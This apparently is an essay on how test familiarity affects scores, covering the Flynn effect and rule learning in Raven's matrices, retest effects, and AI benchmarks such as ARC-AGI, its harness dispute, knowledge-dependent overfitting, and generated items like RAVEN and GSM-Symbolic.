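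To test this, they compared the share of people who solved each item in two groups. The older group was 2,256 young people in Britain, mostly air force recruits, born around 1940 and tested around 1961. The newer group was 1,611 students in four countries, born around 1990. Gains were larger on items with less similar parts, with a correlation of 0.60 after allowing for the number of rules. The number of rules had a correlation of −0.10 with the gains, which was not distinguishable from zero. Each of the five samples in the newer group showed the same basic pattern.

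This is good evidence that the way people approach the items has changed. However, the two groups had almost the same overall success rate, 60% and 63%, because the 1961 group did unusually well for its time. The comparison therefore shows that the pattern of successes changed, but it doesn't directly explain a rise in the total. The groups also differed in country and in the balance of men and women, and Fox and Mitchum had to assume that both generations saw the same parts in each figure.

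Their second study used wrong answers as well as right ones. Wrong options in Raven's test often contain part of the solution, so a person's choice can reveal which rules they found. The participants were 151 people with an average age of 19 and 72 with an average age of 73, tested between 2008 and 2010. The younger group averaged 17.1 correct answers out of 32, and the older group averaged 10.8. When a younger and an older person had the same score, the older one had typically found more of the rules. The same total therefore reflected different strengths in the two age groups, a failure of what psychologists call measurement invariance.

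Fox and Mitchum also expected younger people to be better at matching unlike parts than older people with the same scores, but they did not find this. They blame the test, which has few wrong options that would reveal such a difference. That explanation is plausible, but the most direct prediction remains unconfirmed in this study. Age was a further problem, since people in their seventies differ from teenagers in more than their year of birth.

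A follow-up, *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* (Fox and Mitchum, 2014), removed the age difference. It used records from a long-running study in Long Beach, California, to compare 511 people born by 1920 with 723 born between 1921 and 1940, all tested between the ages of 58 and 79. The tests asked them to continue a series of letters or of months and days.

Some letter series have a pattern that is easy to see. In "gxhxixj_", every second letter is x. In "pqqprssrtuu_", no letter stays fixed from one group to the next, so the solver has to notice that each group of four reads the same backwards, which gives t. The later-born of the two groups compared scored higher overall by 0.38 standard deviations, or about 6 IQ points. As predicted, they also did better on the more abstract series than earlier-born people with the same general level of performance. This difference was statistically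 clear even though only about 20 years separated the groups.

This makes the theory more convincing, since it covers a second type of test and people of the same age. Its weakness is that it explains what changed in people's thinking but not why. Fox and Mitchum did not measure schooling, work or exposure to puzzles, so their data cannot show where the habit came from.

### Giving people the rules, or more practice

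Differences between generations can always have hidden causes, so experiments on the same puzzles are useful. Loesche, Wiley and Hasselhorn (2015), in *How Knowing the Rules Affects Solving the Raven Advanced Progressive Matrices Test*, told some people the rules before they started, which should have removed the need to discover them. Eye tracking suggested that people who knew the rules were more likely to work out the answer from the grid before looking at the options.

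Working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once, still strongly predicted who did well. In two of the experiments, it predicted scores better among people who knew the rules than among those who did not. So the items are not trivial for people who know the rules, but the test measures something different for them. Because they don't have to discover the rules, more of their score depends on keeping track of several rules together.

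Changing the figures can have a similar effect. Fox and Mitchum cite a 2007 experiment in which Meo, Roberts and Marucci replaced the shapes in Raven's items with letters but kept the logic the same. The letter versions were easiest, versions with unfamiliar letter-like symbols were harder, and the original items were hardest. With letters, solvers can see at once which parts belong together, so two items with identical rules can require quite different amounts of reasoning.

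People also improve just by taking a test again. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) pooled 786 results from 122 studies of people who took cognitive tests up to four times. This meta-analysis and three earlier ones estimated the gain from the first test to the second at 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations, or roughly 3.5 to 6 IQ points. That is about as much as the Flynn effect raises scores on a test like Raven's in a decade.

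One of the earlier analyses, by Hausknecht and colleagues (2007), found that people's scores rose more when they had coaching between tests, and more when they retook the identical test than when they took a different version. Some of the improvement must therefore come from remembering particular questions, which replacing the questions would prevent. Knowing the format and the general method would still help on a new version.

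Total scores cannot show which part of the task people got better at, a limitation that Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026), in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, raise about most of this research. Lozano, Embretson and Revuelta (2025), in *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Within-Test Practice Effects in Progressive Matrices*, looked at each rule separately within a single sitting. They used the answers of 765 military recruits to 34 matrix items written according to Carpenter and colleagues' five rules. In simplified form, their model is

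log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty of the item's rules + practice effect × earlier uses of those rules

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so zero means an even chance. Each rule has its own practice effect, which is positive if the rule gets easier with use and negative if it gets harder.

Quantitative progression, where something grows or shrinks by steps, was the only rule that became easier for the group as a whole. Its practice effect was 0.095 for each earlier use, so someone with an even chance of solving an item with this rule would have about a 62% chance after five more uses, if nothing else changed. Adding and subtracting figures became easier for only 19% of the recruits, and these tended to be people who did better on separate ability tests. It became harder for most of the others. The constant rule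 and the distribution of two values also became harder, while the distribution of three values showed no clear change.

Lozano and colleagues suggest that fatigue or fading attention made some rules harder. They also admit that their model ignores any extra difficulty from combining rules, and none of the models they tried fitted the data well. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that people simply pick up the rules as they go along. Most people learn rather little from half an hour or so of puzzles. If familiarity with such rules explains much of the Flynn effect, that familiarity probably came from years of schooling and daily life.

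### Test-specific skill or better reasoning

Psychologists disagree about what the generational gains are. Armstrong and Woodley think these gains are closely related to the ones people make when they retake a test. They argue that scores rise most on tests where a few rules solve most of the items, because people get better at finding and reusing those rules while their general intelligence stays about the same.

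Armstrong and Woodley distinguish two ways this could happen. People may have met the particular rules before, for example in school or in puzzle books, or they may have become better at discovering rules of any kind. The researchers think both played a part but do not know how much the first adds to the second.

As evidence, they rated 14 tests from 1 to 4 by how much each depends on a small set of rules. Raven's test got a 4, and tests such as drawing a man got a 1. The ratings correlated at 0.60 with the size of the Flynn effect on each test. But they made the ratings themselves, already knowing that Raven's test had the largest gains. The correlation also depends heavily on that test. Without its two versions, the figures in their table give a correlation of only about 0.26, which could easily be chance with 12 tests left. Cattell's test also fits the pattern poorly, with a rating of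 3 but one of the smallest gains.

Their better argument is that if people had become more intelligent across the board, the gains should be largest on the tests that best reflect general ability, or Spearman's g. Armstrong and Woodley cite a meta-analysis of over 17,000 people in which gains were, if anything, smaller on those tests, with a correlation of −0.38. Gains from taking a test twice show a similar pattern. The similarity is suggestive, but the two kinds of gain can have different causes even if neither reflects an increase in g.

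Flynn at first doubted that the gains were gains in intelligence at all, but by 2007 he was arguing that modern life had taught people to reason more abstractly. A century ago, most people worked with concrete things and had little use for symbols beyond familiar letters and numbers. Later generations grew up sorting things into categories and treating abstract questions as worth answering.

One of his examples is the question "What do dusk and dawn have in common?" A child might say that both are times of day, or that the sky is half-lit. A child who keeps looking may find the better answer, that both separate day from night. By the 2000s, the average American child scored at about the 94th percentile of their grandparents' generation on questions like this.

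Scores on the Similarities test have risen by about 4 points a decade. This rise is hard to explain with a narrow version of the rule account, because the test contains no matrices and its questions are in words. Whatever people learned helped them with more than one kind of puzzle, and Fox and Mitchum's results with letters and months support this conclusion.

Arithmetic and vocabulary scores rose much less than scores on abstract puzzles, which is hard to explain if reasoning improved in general. Fox and Mitchum reasonably suggest that everyone already knows what an arithmetic question looks like, so skill at working out unfamiliar tasks helps little with it. On this view, the gains are real improvements in a limited skill that matters most on tests that are unlike schoolwork and repeat the same structure from item to item.

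Giangrande and colleagues provide some of the best recent evidence, from 1,187 children in Louisville who took IQ tests between 1957 and 1999. Scores rose by about 3 points a decade on both the verbal and non-verbal parts. But a rise in general ability alone could not explain the pattern on 8 of the 11 subtests. Several of the non-verbal puzzles gained more than such a rise would predict, and several of the verbal tests gained less.

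Some researchers call gains like these "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues reject the label, noting that nobody dismisses the effects of a brain injury because the damage does not correspond to g. They are right that a gain can be valuable without being a gain in g, but a test score can still overstate how much reasoning has improved. If Raven's scores rise by 28 points while arithmetic scores barely change, it would be badly wrong to interpret the whole rise as better reasoning.

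The evidence so far favours the view that people learned something broader than the tricks of one test but narrower than intelligence. A cleaner comparison would give two generations a puzzle whose rules were new to both, but researchers can't give a test written now to people as they were at age 20 in 1961.

### Secret items from a familiar puzzle family

AI developers can train a model on a family of puzzles far more thoroughly than any school could train its pupils. Suppose a developer trains a model on a million generated matrix items that follow Carpenter and colleagues' five rules. An evaluator then writes 60 new items using the same rules and keeps them secret. A search of the training data would find no copies of the new items, but the model may still score very well on them, just as practice on other maths problems raised models' scores on a benchmark of word problems.

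The human evidence helps explain why keeping test items secret does so little to prevent models from learning the rules of abstract puzzles. Secrecy stops a model from memorizing answers, but a secret item can still be a very familiar kind of problem.

The comparison with people has limits. Generations of people picked up their skill from schooling and ordinary life, and it helped them with verbal questions as well as figures. A model trained only on generated matrices might learn something narrower, such as how to check five known rules in turn. A high score on the secret items could reflect either that narrow skill or a general ability to discover rules.

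To separate these possibilities, an evaluator would need some items with a rule that the training puzzles did not contain. New shapes and colours alone would not be enough, and could even make the items easier, as letters did for people. If the model's accuracy fell sharply on the items with the new rule, while people new to both kinds of item found them about equally hard, the model's high score on the other items would mostly reflect practice with the five rules.

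## ARC-AGI, a puzzle test that assumes only basic shared knowledge

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. ARC-AGI is the fullest attempt so far at a culture-fair test for machines. Each puzzle has a different rule, whereas Raven's matrices use five types of rule.

### Chollet's argument

Chollet starts from two old definitions of AI. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined it as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy's definition, as later paraphrased, was about making machines do tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for.

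Most benchmarks have followed Minsky and measured skill at particular tasks. Chollet thinks this is a mistake if the aim is to measure intelligence, because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge or adding training data, as with the chess program. He concludes that a task demonstrates intelligence only if it consists of acquiring new skills over a broad range.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. His definition accounts for the range of tasks, how much they differ from what the system has already seen, its initial knowledge, and its experience since. Suppose two programs each solve 30 of 40 new puzzles, but one trained on a million similar puzzles and the other on none. An ordinary benchmark would give them the same score, but Chollet would consider the second program more intelligent.

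The designer of a test made this way has to state what knowledge it assumes. Chollet chose "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for things that children understand very early, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say in *ARC Prize 2025* that children usually acquire this knowledge before age four, and they consider it universal.

Listing the knowledge a test assumes is more honest than using the old label "culture-free". Cole argued that every test item comes from some culture, and Chollet's published list in effect describes the culture his items come from. Critics can check it for knowledge that some test-takers might lack.

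The list covers what people need to know to understand the puzzles' rules, but not what they need to be comfortable with the format. Looking for a hidden rule in a row of coloured diagrams is rather like schoolwork, and the Indian results on Raven's matrices give reason to doubt that all children find it equally natural. Anyone using ARC-AGI to compare groups of people would have to check it as carefully as Raven's test.

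### A worked task

A task shows a few pairs of grids, usually three. In each pair, the same rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new input. Here is an invented task, simpler than most real ones:

```
Example 1        Example 2          Test

2 2 0 0 1        3 3 0 4 4          8 8 8 0 6
2 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0          8 8 8 0 0
0 0 1 0 0        3 0 3 0 0          0 0 0 0 6
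0 0 1 0 2        3 0 0 0 0          6 0 8 0 6
1 0 0 0 2        3 0 3 0 4          6 0 0 0 0

Output: 1 1 1    Output: 3 3 3 3    Output: ?
```

Each number stands for a colour, and 0 is the background. People see coloured squares, while language models usually get the numbers.

The output in example 1 uses colour 1, which fills four cells, although colour 2 fills five, so the rule cannot be to pick the colour that covers the most cells. Example 2 rules out picking the colour that covers the fewest, because its output uses colour 3, which fills seven cells, while colour 4 fills three.

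Counting shapes instead of cells works for both examples. Example 1 has three separate shapes in colour 1 and two in colour 2. Example 2 has four in colour 3 and two in colour 4. The colour with more shapes fills the output, one cell per shape. The test grid has three shapes in colour 6 and two in colour 8, so the answer is 6 6 6.

The solver needs to recognise that touching cells of the same colour form one object, and to count to four. Unlike Raven's test, ARC-AGI gives no options to choose from. The solver has to produce every cell of the output grid, which can be up to 30 by 30 in a real task, and gets two attempts.

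### Public, semi-private and private items

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the test and an annual competition. Its technical report on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also gives a history of the first two.

| Version | What the test-taker does | Hidden items | Human testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infers one rule from pairs of grids | A private set, plus 100 semi-private tasks | Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks |
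| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with rules that have more steps or interact | 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks | More than 400 people took part, and at least two solved each task |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Works out how to play a game without instructions | 55 semi-private and 55 private games | Ten people tried each game, and at least two finished it |

Each version of ARC-AGI has public, semi-private and private items. ARC Prize uses the semi-private items to test commercial models, which means sending them to the companies' servers, where they could leak. It keeps the private items for the competition, in which systems run offline on limited hardware.

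ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the tasks. In the two newer versions, this means that at least two testers solved each task, which is a much weaker claim than saying a typical person would solve them all. The average task took people about 30 seconds in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second.

### Scores on the grid puzzles

The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. By 2024 the best score on ARC-AGI-1 was 53.5%. The main advance was test-time training, in which a system adjusts a model's parameters using the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve.

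OpenAI's o3 did well on the semi-private tasks in December 2024, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) said that people would have to update their intuitions about AI as a result. Models like o3 write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, models that answer without this step still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, even though they were far larger than the models of 2019.

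ARC-AGI-2 was meant to be harder for reasoning models, and at first it was. The winner of the 2025 competition, a team from NVIDIA, scored 24.03% with a small model trained on many artificial puzzles. Commercial models did better with larger budgets. ARC Prize (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, for $2.20 per task. The company Poetiq wrote software that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers, which raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to about $31 per task.

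A year later the winning score was 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, achieved this score on the private tasks, and that four teams passed the 85% target. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the system ran offline on hidden tasks.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system from the same competition, which scored 87.22 on the leaderboard visible to contestants during the contest. It uses a freely available language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four modest graphics processors. Several copies of the model each write a program to turn the input grids into the output grids, run it on the examples and fix it when it fails. Another step then inspects the solutions and revises the answers. Frieder credits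 the result to the combination of many design choices rather than any single one.

### The colour code and knowledge-dependent overfitting

While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI in 2025, ARC Prize noticed that the model had written "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." in its reasoning. ARC-AGI uses those colours for 3 and 6, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or colours. Nothing about the number 3 suggests green, so the model had almost certainly learned the colour code from ARC-AGI material in its training data.

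The public tasks use the same colours, so this doesn't show that Gemini had seen the hidden tasks. Chollet and colleagues take it as evidence of a different problem they call knowledge-dependent overfitting. This happens when a model learns so much about a family of tasks that it does well even on new ones from that family, but its score overstates how well it would cope with anything else. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a model memorizes particular examples and fails on new ones.

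The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes how a developer could use the public puzzles to prepare a model for the hidden ones. The model generates new puzzles in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them. Software checks the answers, which is easy because each grid is either right or wrong. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats the process, perhaps for millions of puzzles. If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough, few of them will still be effectively new to the model.

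Giving every puzzle its own rule is therefore a weaker defence than it seems. It prevents anyone from learning five rules and applying them everywhere, but people can invent only a limited number of rules from objects, counting and geometry. A model trained on a million puzzles may have seen most of these rules, or at least their components. My invented shape-counting task would hardly be new to it.

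The quotation is good evidence of exposure to such material, but ARC Prize could not tell whether companies had trained on it deliberately or how much it had raised scores.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

ARC Prize changed the format completely in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to discover what these actions do and how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

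The designers again allowed only core knowledge, which now included basic physics, such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some objects pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers, pictures of recognisable things such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green meaning "go". These rules would have excluded the phonographs and tennis courts in the army tests of 1917. But the games still have levels, moves and a way to win, which are familiar to anyone who plays video games. ARC Prize tested people at a centre in San Francisco, where most adults have probably seen a video game.

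To check that the games were novel, the designers also asked whether one program could play two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games probably shared too many rules. The designers deliberately made the hidden games harder than the 25 public ones and different from them, so that practice on the public games would help less.

The score compares the number of actions that a system takes with the number that people took on their first try:

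level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human figure for a level is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A system that beats the human figure gets a small bonus. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a system that matches the human figure on the first three levels and gets no further scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%.

This formula lowers the scores of systems that try everything until something works. It also implements part of Chollet's definition, since fewer actions mean less experience with the game. But it doesn't account for anything the system learned before the game began, which was the other half of his argument.

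The human figure is the median result among people who completed the level, excluding those who gave up, so a score of 100% represents a typical successful player. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from ARC Prize's game records that the average human tester scored 48%.

The best AI model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

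### The harness dispute

A harness is the software around a model during a test, which determines what the model can remember, which tools it has and how it acts. ARC Prize kept its official harness deliberately plain. A short prompt told the model that it was playing a game and should win, and the model replied with its next action. The model could leave notes for itself in the reply but had no tools.

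OpenAI objected in July 2026 that this setup made its model lose earlier information. GPT-5.6 Sol does most of its reasoning privately, separate from its reply, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI reran the 25 public games, this time keeping the model's private reasoning and summarizing old material when the record grew too long (compaction). The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex both use these settings and that it trains its models with them, so a test without them measures a setup that nobody uses.

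The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize wanted every company's model to play under the same conditions, so it used a standard harness without settings particular to one provider. Comparisons can easily mislead when conditions differ, as OpenAI's own comparison shows. Its 38.3% looked better than the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored, but the 38.3% came from the public games, which are easier. The Opus score probably came from the semi-private games, since it was about four times the previous record of 7.8% on those games.

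Another reason for the foundation to be wary of harnesses is that people can put their own intelligence into them. In one public game, a harness from researchers at Duke raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

Several teams have since shown how much a harness can raise scores. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 85.1% with a harness that has the model predict the result of its actions and check the prediction. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program and plan with it. They used a second model to rerun the games that had gone badly and kept the higher score, which inflates the total.

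These systems are interesting engineering, but their scores on the public games are poor evidence of general ability, because designers can study those games as long as they like. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Outside researchers still have little choice but to use the public games. *Schema* (2026), the full paper on the program-writing harness, notes that ARC Prize does not release the hidden games for academic use.

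In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet sensibly ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to all of a company's customers, provided the settings and costs are clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes results from two setups. Its Standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward, and its Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning state between moves and uses compaction.

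The difference was large for OpenAI's next model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Reducing the model's reasoning to the medium setting lowered the score to 38.6% with the Standard harness, but only to 98.4% with the adapter.

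The table shows semi-private scores from ARC Prize's September post and the December results as Faisal reports them:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

I think OpenAI has the better argument about what the test should measure. The human testers remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, and nobody would test how well a person learns a game by wiping their memory after every turn and handing them their notes. A model that fails under those conditions may do so because it is bad at learning or only because it is bad at taking notes.

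ARC Prize's reason still matters for comparing companies. But identical conditions may not be equally fair to every model, just as pencil and paper were not equally fair to Serpell's English and Zambian children. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points with the Standard harness and by 2.5 with the adapters. Someone who saw only the Standard results would badly overestimate the difference in ability between the two models. A drawback of the adapters is that outsiders cannot inspect the reasoning state they preserve.

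### Ability or training for the format

AI systems' scores rose from 24% to 91% on the private grid puzzles in a year, and from under 1% to 100% on the semi-private games in about nine months. The models probably became better at working out unfamiliar rules, and developers probably became better at preparing them for these tests, but people disagree about how much each contributed.

Preparation clearly affected scores on the grid puzzles. The 2025 winner trained on artificial puzzles, and Gemini had learned the colour code. By then, all four major American AI companies were reporting ARC-AGI scores when they released models, which gave them a reason to want high ones. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes the first version as falling to the same process of optimization as many benchmarks before it.

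A few unusual systems have solved some of the puzzles without any such preparation. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts from random parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger got 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with a program that uses no neural network. It searches for short rules that explain the examples, using hand-written detectors for core knowledge. In Chollet's terms, some of its skill comes from built-in knowledge, though the test openly assumes that knowledge. Both scores are far below 91%.

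The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of ability. The hidden games have different mechanics from the public ones, so training on imitations of the public games would not have covered them as thoroughly. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also saw the model describe the games as sets of logical rules and invent shorthand to track them. The model seems to have been working out how each game functions, though it could also have learned this habit by practising on similar games.

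ARC Prize's *ARC Prize 2026: ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* says that the games "can't be memorized" because of the hidden set. This is about right for the fully private games. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition by scoring 72.56% on those games with a system that ran offline, and it is hard to see how stored answers could explain that score.

The semi-private games are less secure because ARC Prize had already used them to test GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's servers before GPT-6 Astra played them. ARC Prize considers the risk of a leak small, and I know of no evidence that one happened. But the near-perfect scores all come from this set, and the best score on the fully private games is nearly 30 points lower. Much of that gap must be due to the competition's limits on hardware and time, so it is not a sign of cheating.

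Even perfectly hidden test items cannot show how a system would do on a different family of tasks, which is the main question. This limit is especially clear with the competition systems, because their designers built them for ARC-AGI. Frieder's system never trained on the test games, but one version used a model trained further on recordings of the system's own attempts at tasks.

Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team connects the games with the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge found with Claude, because both require setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. Such a proof makes it very hard to argue that current models can only do puzzles they have practised, but we can't use it to work out how much of a particular ARC-AGI-3 score came from practice.

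Models that predate the test scored under 1%. This seems to favour the view that later models trained for the format, but the low scores may be partly due to the official harness, which discarded the earlier models' reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games with the official harness and 50.2% on the easier public games with NVIDIA's harness.

ARC Prize could still run the experiment properly by giving GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 the hidden games with their reasoning preserved. A high score would mean the models largely had the ability before anyone had much chance to train for the games. A low score would be harder to interpret, since newer models are also better in general. ARC Prize had published a few preview games in 2025, so even these models might have had some exposure to the format.

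The next version, ARC-AGI-4, will probably not show how much of the ARC-AGI-3 score came from practice. Faisal reports that ARC Prize aims to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones. If models do badly at first, the format may be new to them, or invention may be harder than learning a game. To measure the effect of practice, someone would have to change the format while testing the same ability.

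## Generating new items from rules and templates

François Chollet wrote the first 1,000 ARC-AGI tasks by hand. A program can write that many items in seconds, so an evaluator could give every model questions that nobody has seen. Psychologists call this automatic item generation, and they tried it with matrix items in the 1980s.

The hard part is knowing how difficult the new items are. Test designers normally try out hand-written items on people before using them, and Yang and Kunda report that designers may have to throw away up to half. A generator saves that work only if its designer can predict an item's difficulty.

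### Predicting the difficulty of a matrix item

Designers divide an item's features into radicals, which change its difficulty, and incidentals, which should not. In a matrix item, the number of rules is a radical, and the choice of squares or triangles is supposed to be an incidental. Designers who change only incidentals should get a new item as hard as the old one, and they should be able to make an item harder or easier by a predictable amount by changing a radical.

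In 1986 the psychologists Hornke and Habon generated items from rules without a computer. University students produced 648 items by following a written procedure, choosing from fixed lists of rules, directions (along rows or columns) and ways of combining two rules in one figure. When people took the items, those choices explained about 40% of the differences in difficulty. No item had more than two rules, so the number of rules, a major source of difficulty in other studies, could hardly vary.

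Susan Embretson, an American psychologist, developed a fuller method in the 1990s. She began with Carpenter and colleagues' account of how people solve Raven's items, in which more rules make an item harder. That account left out the work of seeing the figures in the first place, so she added three visual features. Figures can lie on top of each other (overlay), merge into one shape (fusion), or appear bent or stretched (distortion). In simplified form, her approach looks like this:

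predicted difficulty = a + b × number of rules + c × overlay + d × fusion + e × distortion

Each visual feature counts as 1 if the item has it and 0 if not. The researcher estimates the weights from people's answers to an existing test. Suppose b, the weight for each added rule, is 0.8 on the log-odds scale. Adding one rule to an item would then lower a 50% chance of solving it to about 31%.

Embretson's program, ITEMGEN, then makes new items with chosen features. People answer them, and the researcher compares the items' predicted and actual difficulty and adjusts the weights. Once the predictions are accurate enough, a computerised test can generate each item at the required difficulty while someone is taking it.

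Later generators have had reasonable but incomplete success. When items from one program were tested alongside Raven's originals, college students found the two sets about equally hard. In a test of another program, 307 people in Germany, Indonesia and Argentina took 23 generated items, and the number and type of rules in each item partly predicted how difficult it was.

Designers can also be wrong about which features are incidental. Wang and Su, who published a generator in 2015, sometimes randomly varied features that had nothing to do with the solution. The logic stayed the same, but people found the items much harder. A feature is therefore incidental only if people's results confirm that varying it doesn't affect difficulty.

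### Wrong answers that give away the right one

AI researchers needed far more items than psychologists did because they wanted to train systems on them. PGM, a 2018 set of generated matrices, has over a million items, and RAVEN, from 2019, has 70,000. RAVEN had a flaw in its answer choices that a few attentive test-takers might have spotted.

Its generator made each wrong answer by changing one feature of the right one. This seems sensible, since a solver who misses any rule will be left with more than one possible answer. But consider a small version with four options:

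| Option | Shape | Shade | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Square | Black | Large |
| B | Triangle | Black | Large |
| C | Triangle | White | Large |
| D | Triangle | Black | Small |

Three of the four options are triangles, three are black and three are large, so we can tell without looking at the puzzle that the answer must be B, the large black triangle.

RAVEN items have eight options, so random guessing scores 12.5% on average. Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, note that networks trained on the answer choices alone could score over 90%. People who saw the whole puzzle averaged 84%. If a system could compare the options, a high score on the original RAVEN was therefore very weak evidence that it was reasoning.

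Two teams repaired the dataset in 2021. One made Impartial-RAVEN (I-RAVEN), in which the eight answer options are all the combinations of three features with two values each. In a smaller version with two features, the four options would be a black triangle, a white triangle, a black square and a white square. Each shape and shade appears twice, so a solver can't find the answer by choosing the most common features.

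The other team's version, RAVEN-FAIR, starts with the right answer and adds each new option by changing one feature of any option already in the set. Yang and Kunda point out that, over many items, a solver could still learn to pick the option with the most near neighbours. However, systems trained without seeing the puzzles scored below 20% on both repaired versions.

Another remedy is to offer no answer options, as ARC-AGI does. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) generated 200 text matrices and tested models on them with and without options. Without options, GPT-5's score rose from 54.0% to 60.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56.0% to 38.5%. Small groups of people averaged 43% with options and 44% without. Removing the options therefore stops models from using them as a shortcut, but can also change how the models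 rank. The same benchmark still takes its picture items from the original RAVEN.

### Word problems with new names and numbers

The simplest way to generate items for language models is to turn existing questions into templates. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this in *GSM-Symbolic* with 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. They replaced names and numbers with variables, added conditions to keep the answers sensible, and generated 50 variants of each question.

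In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A harder version lowers the price again, to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. The next version also takes 25% off bills over $10, which makes it $18. The extra clauses are radicals, meaning features that change an item's difficulty. The names and prices were meant to be incidentals, which leave the difficulty unchanged.

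The table gives the percent accuracy of four of the 25 models. The last column is for questions with an added remark that should not affect the answer.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
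| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models had seen some of the original problems and were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning. The evidence for this is weaker than readers might expect from such a well-known paper. GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell when the names and numbers changed, and longer problems are harder for people too.

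The study's statistics were also weak. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* criticised the study for treating the score on the original 100 questions as exact. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is larger than most of the drops. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

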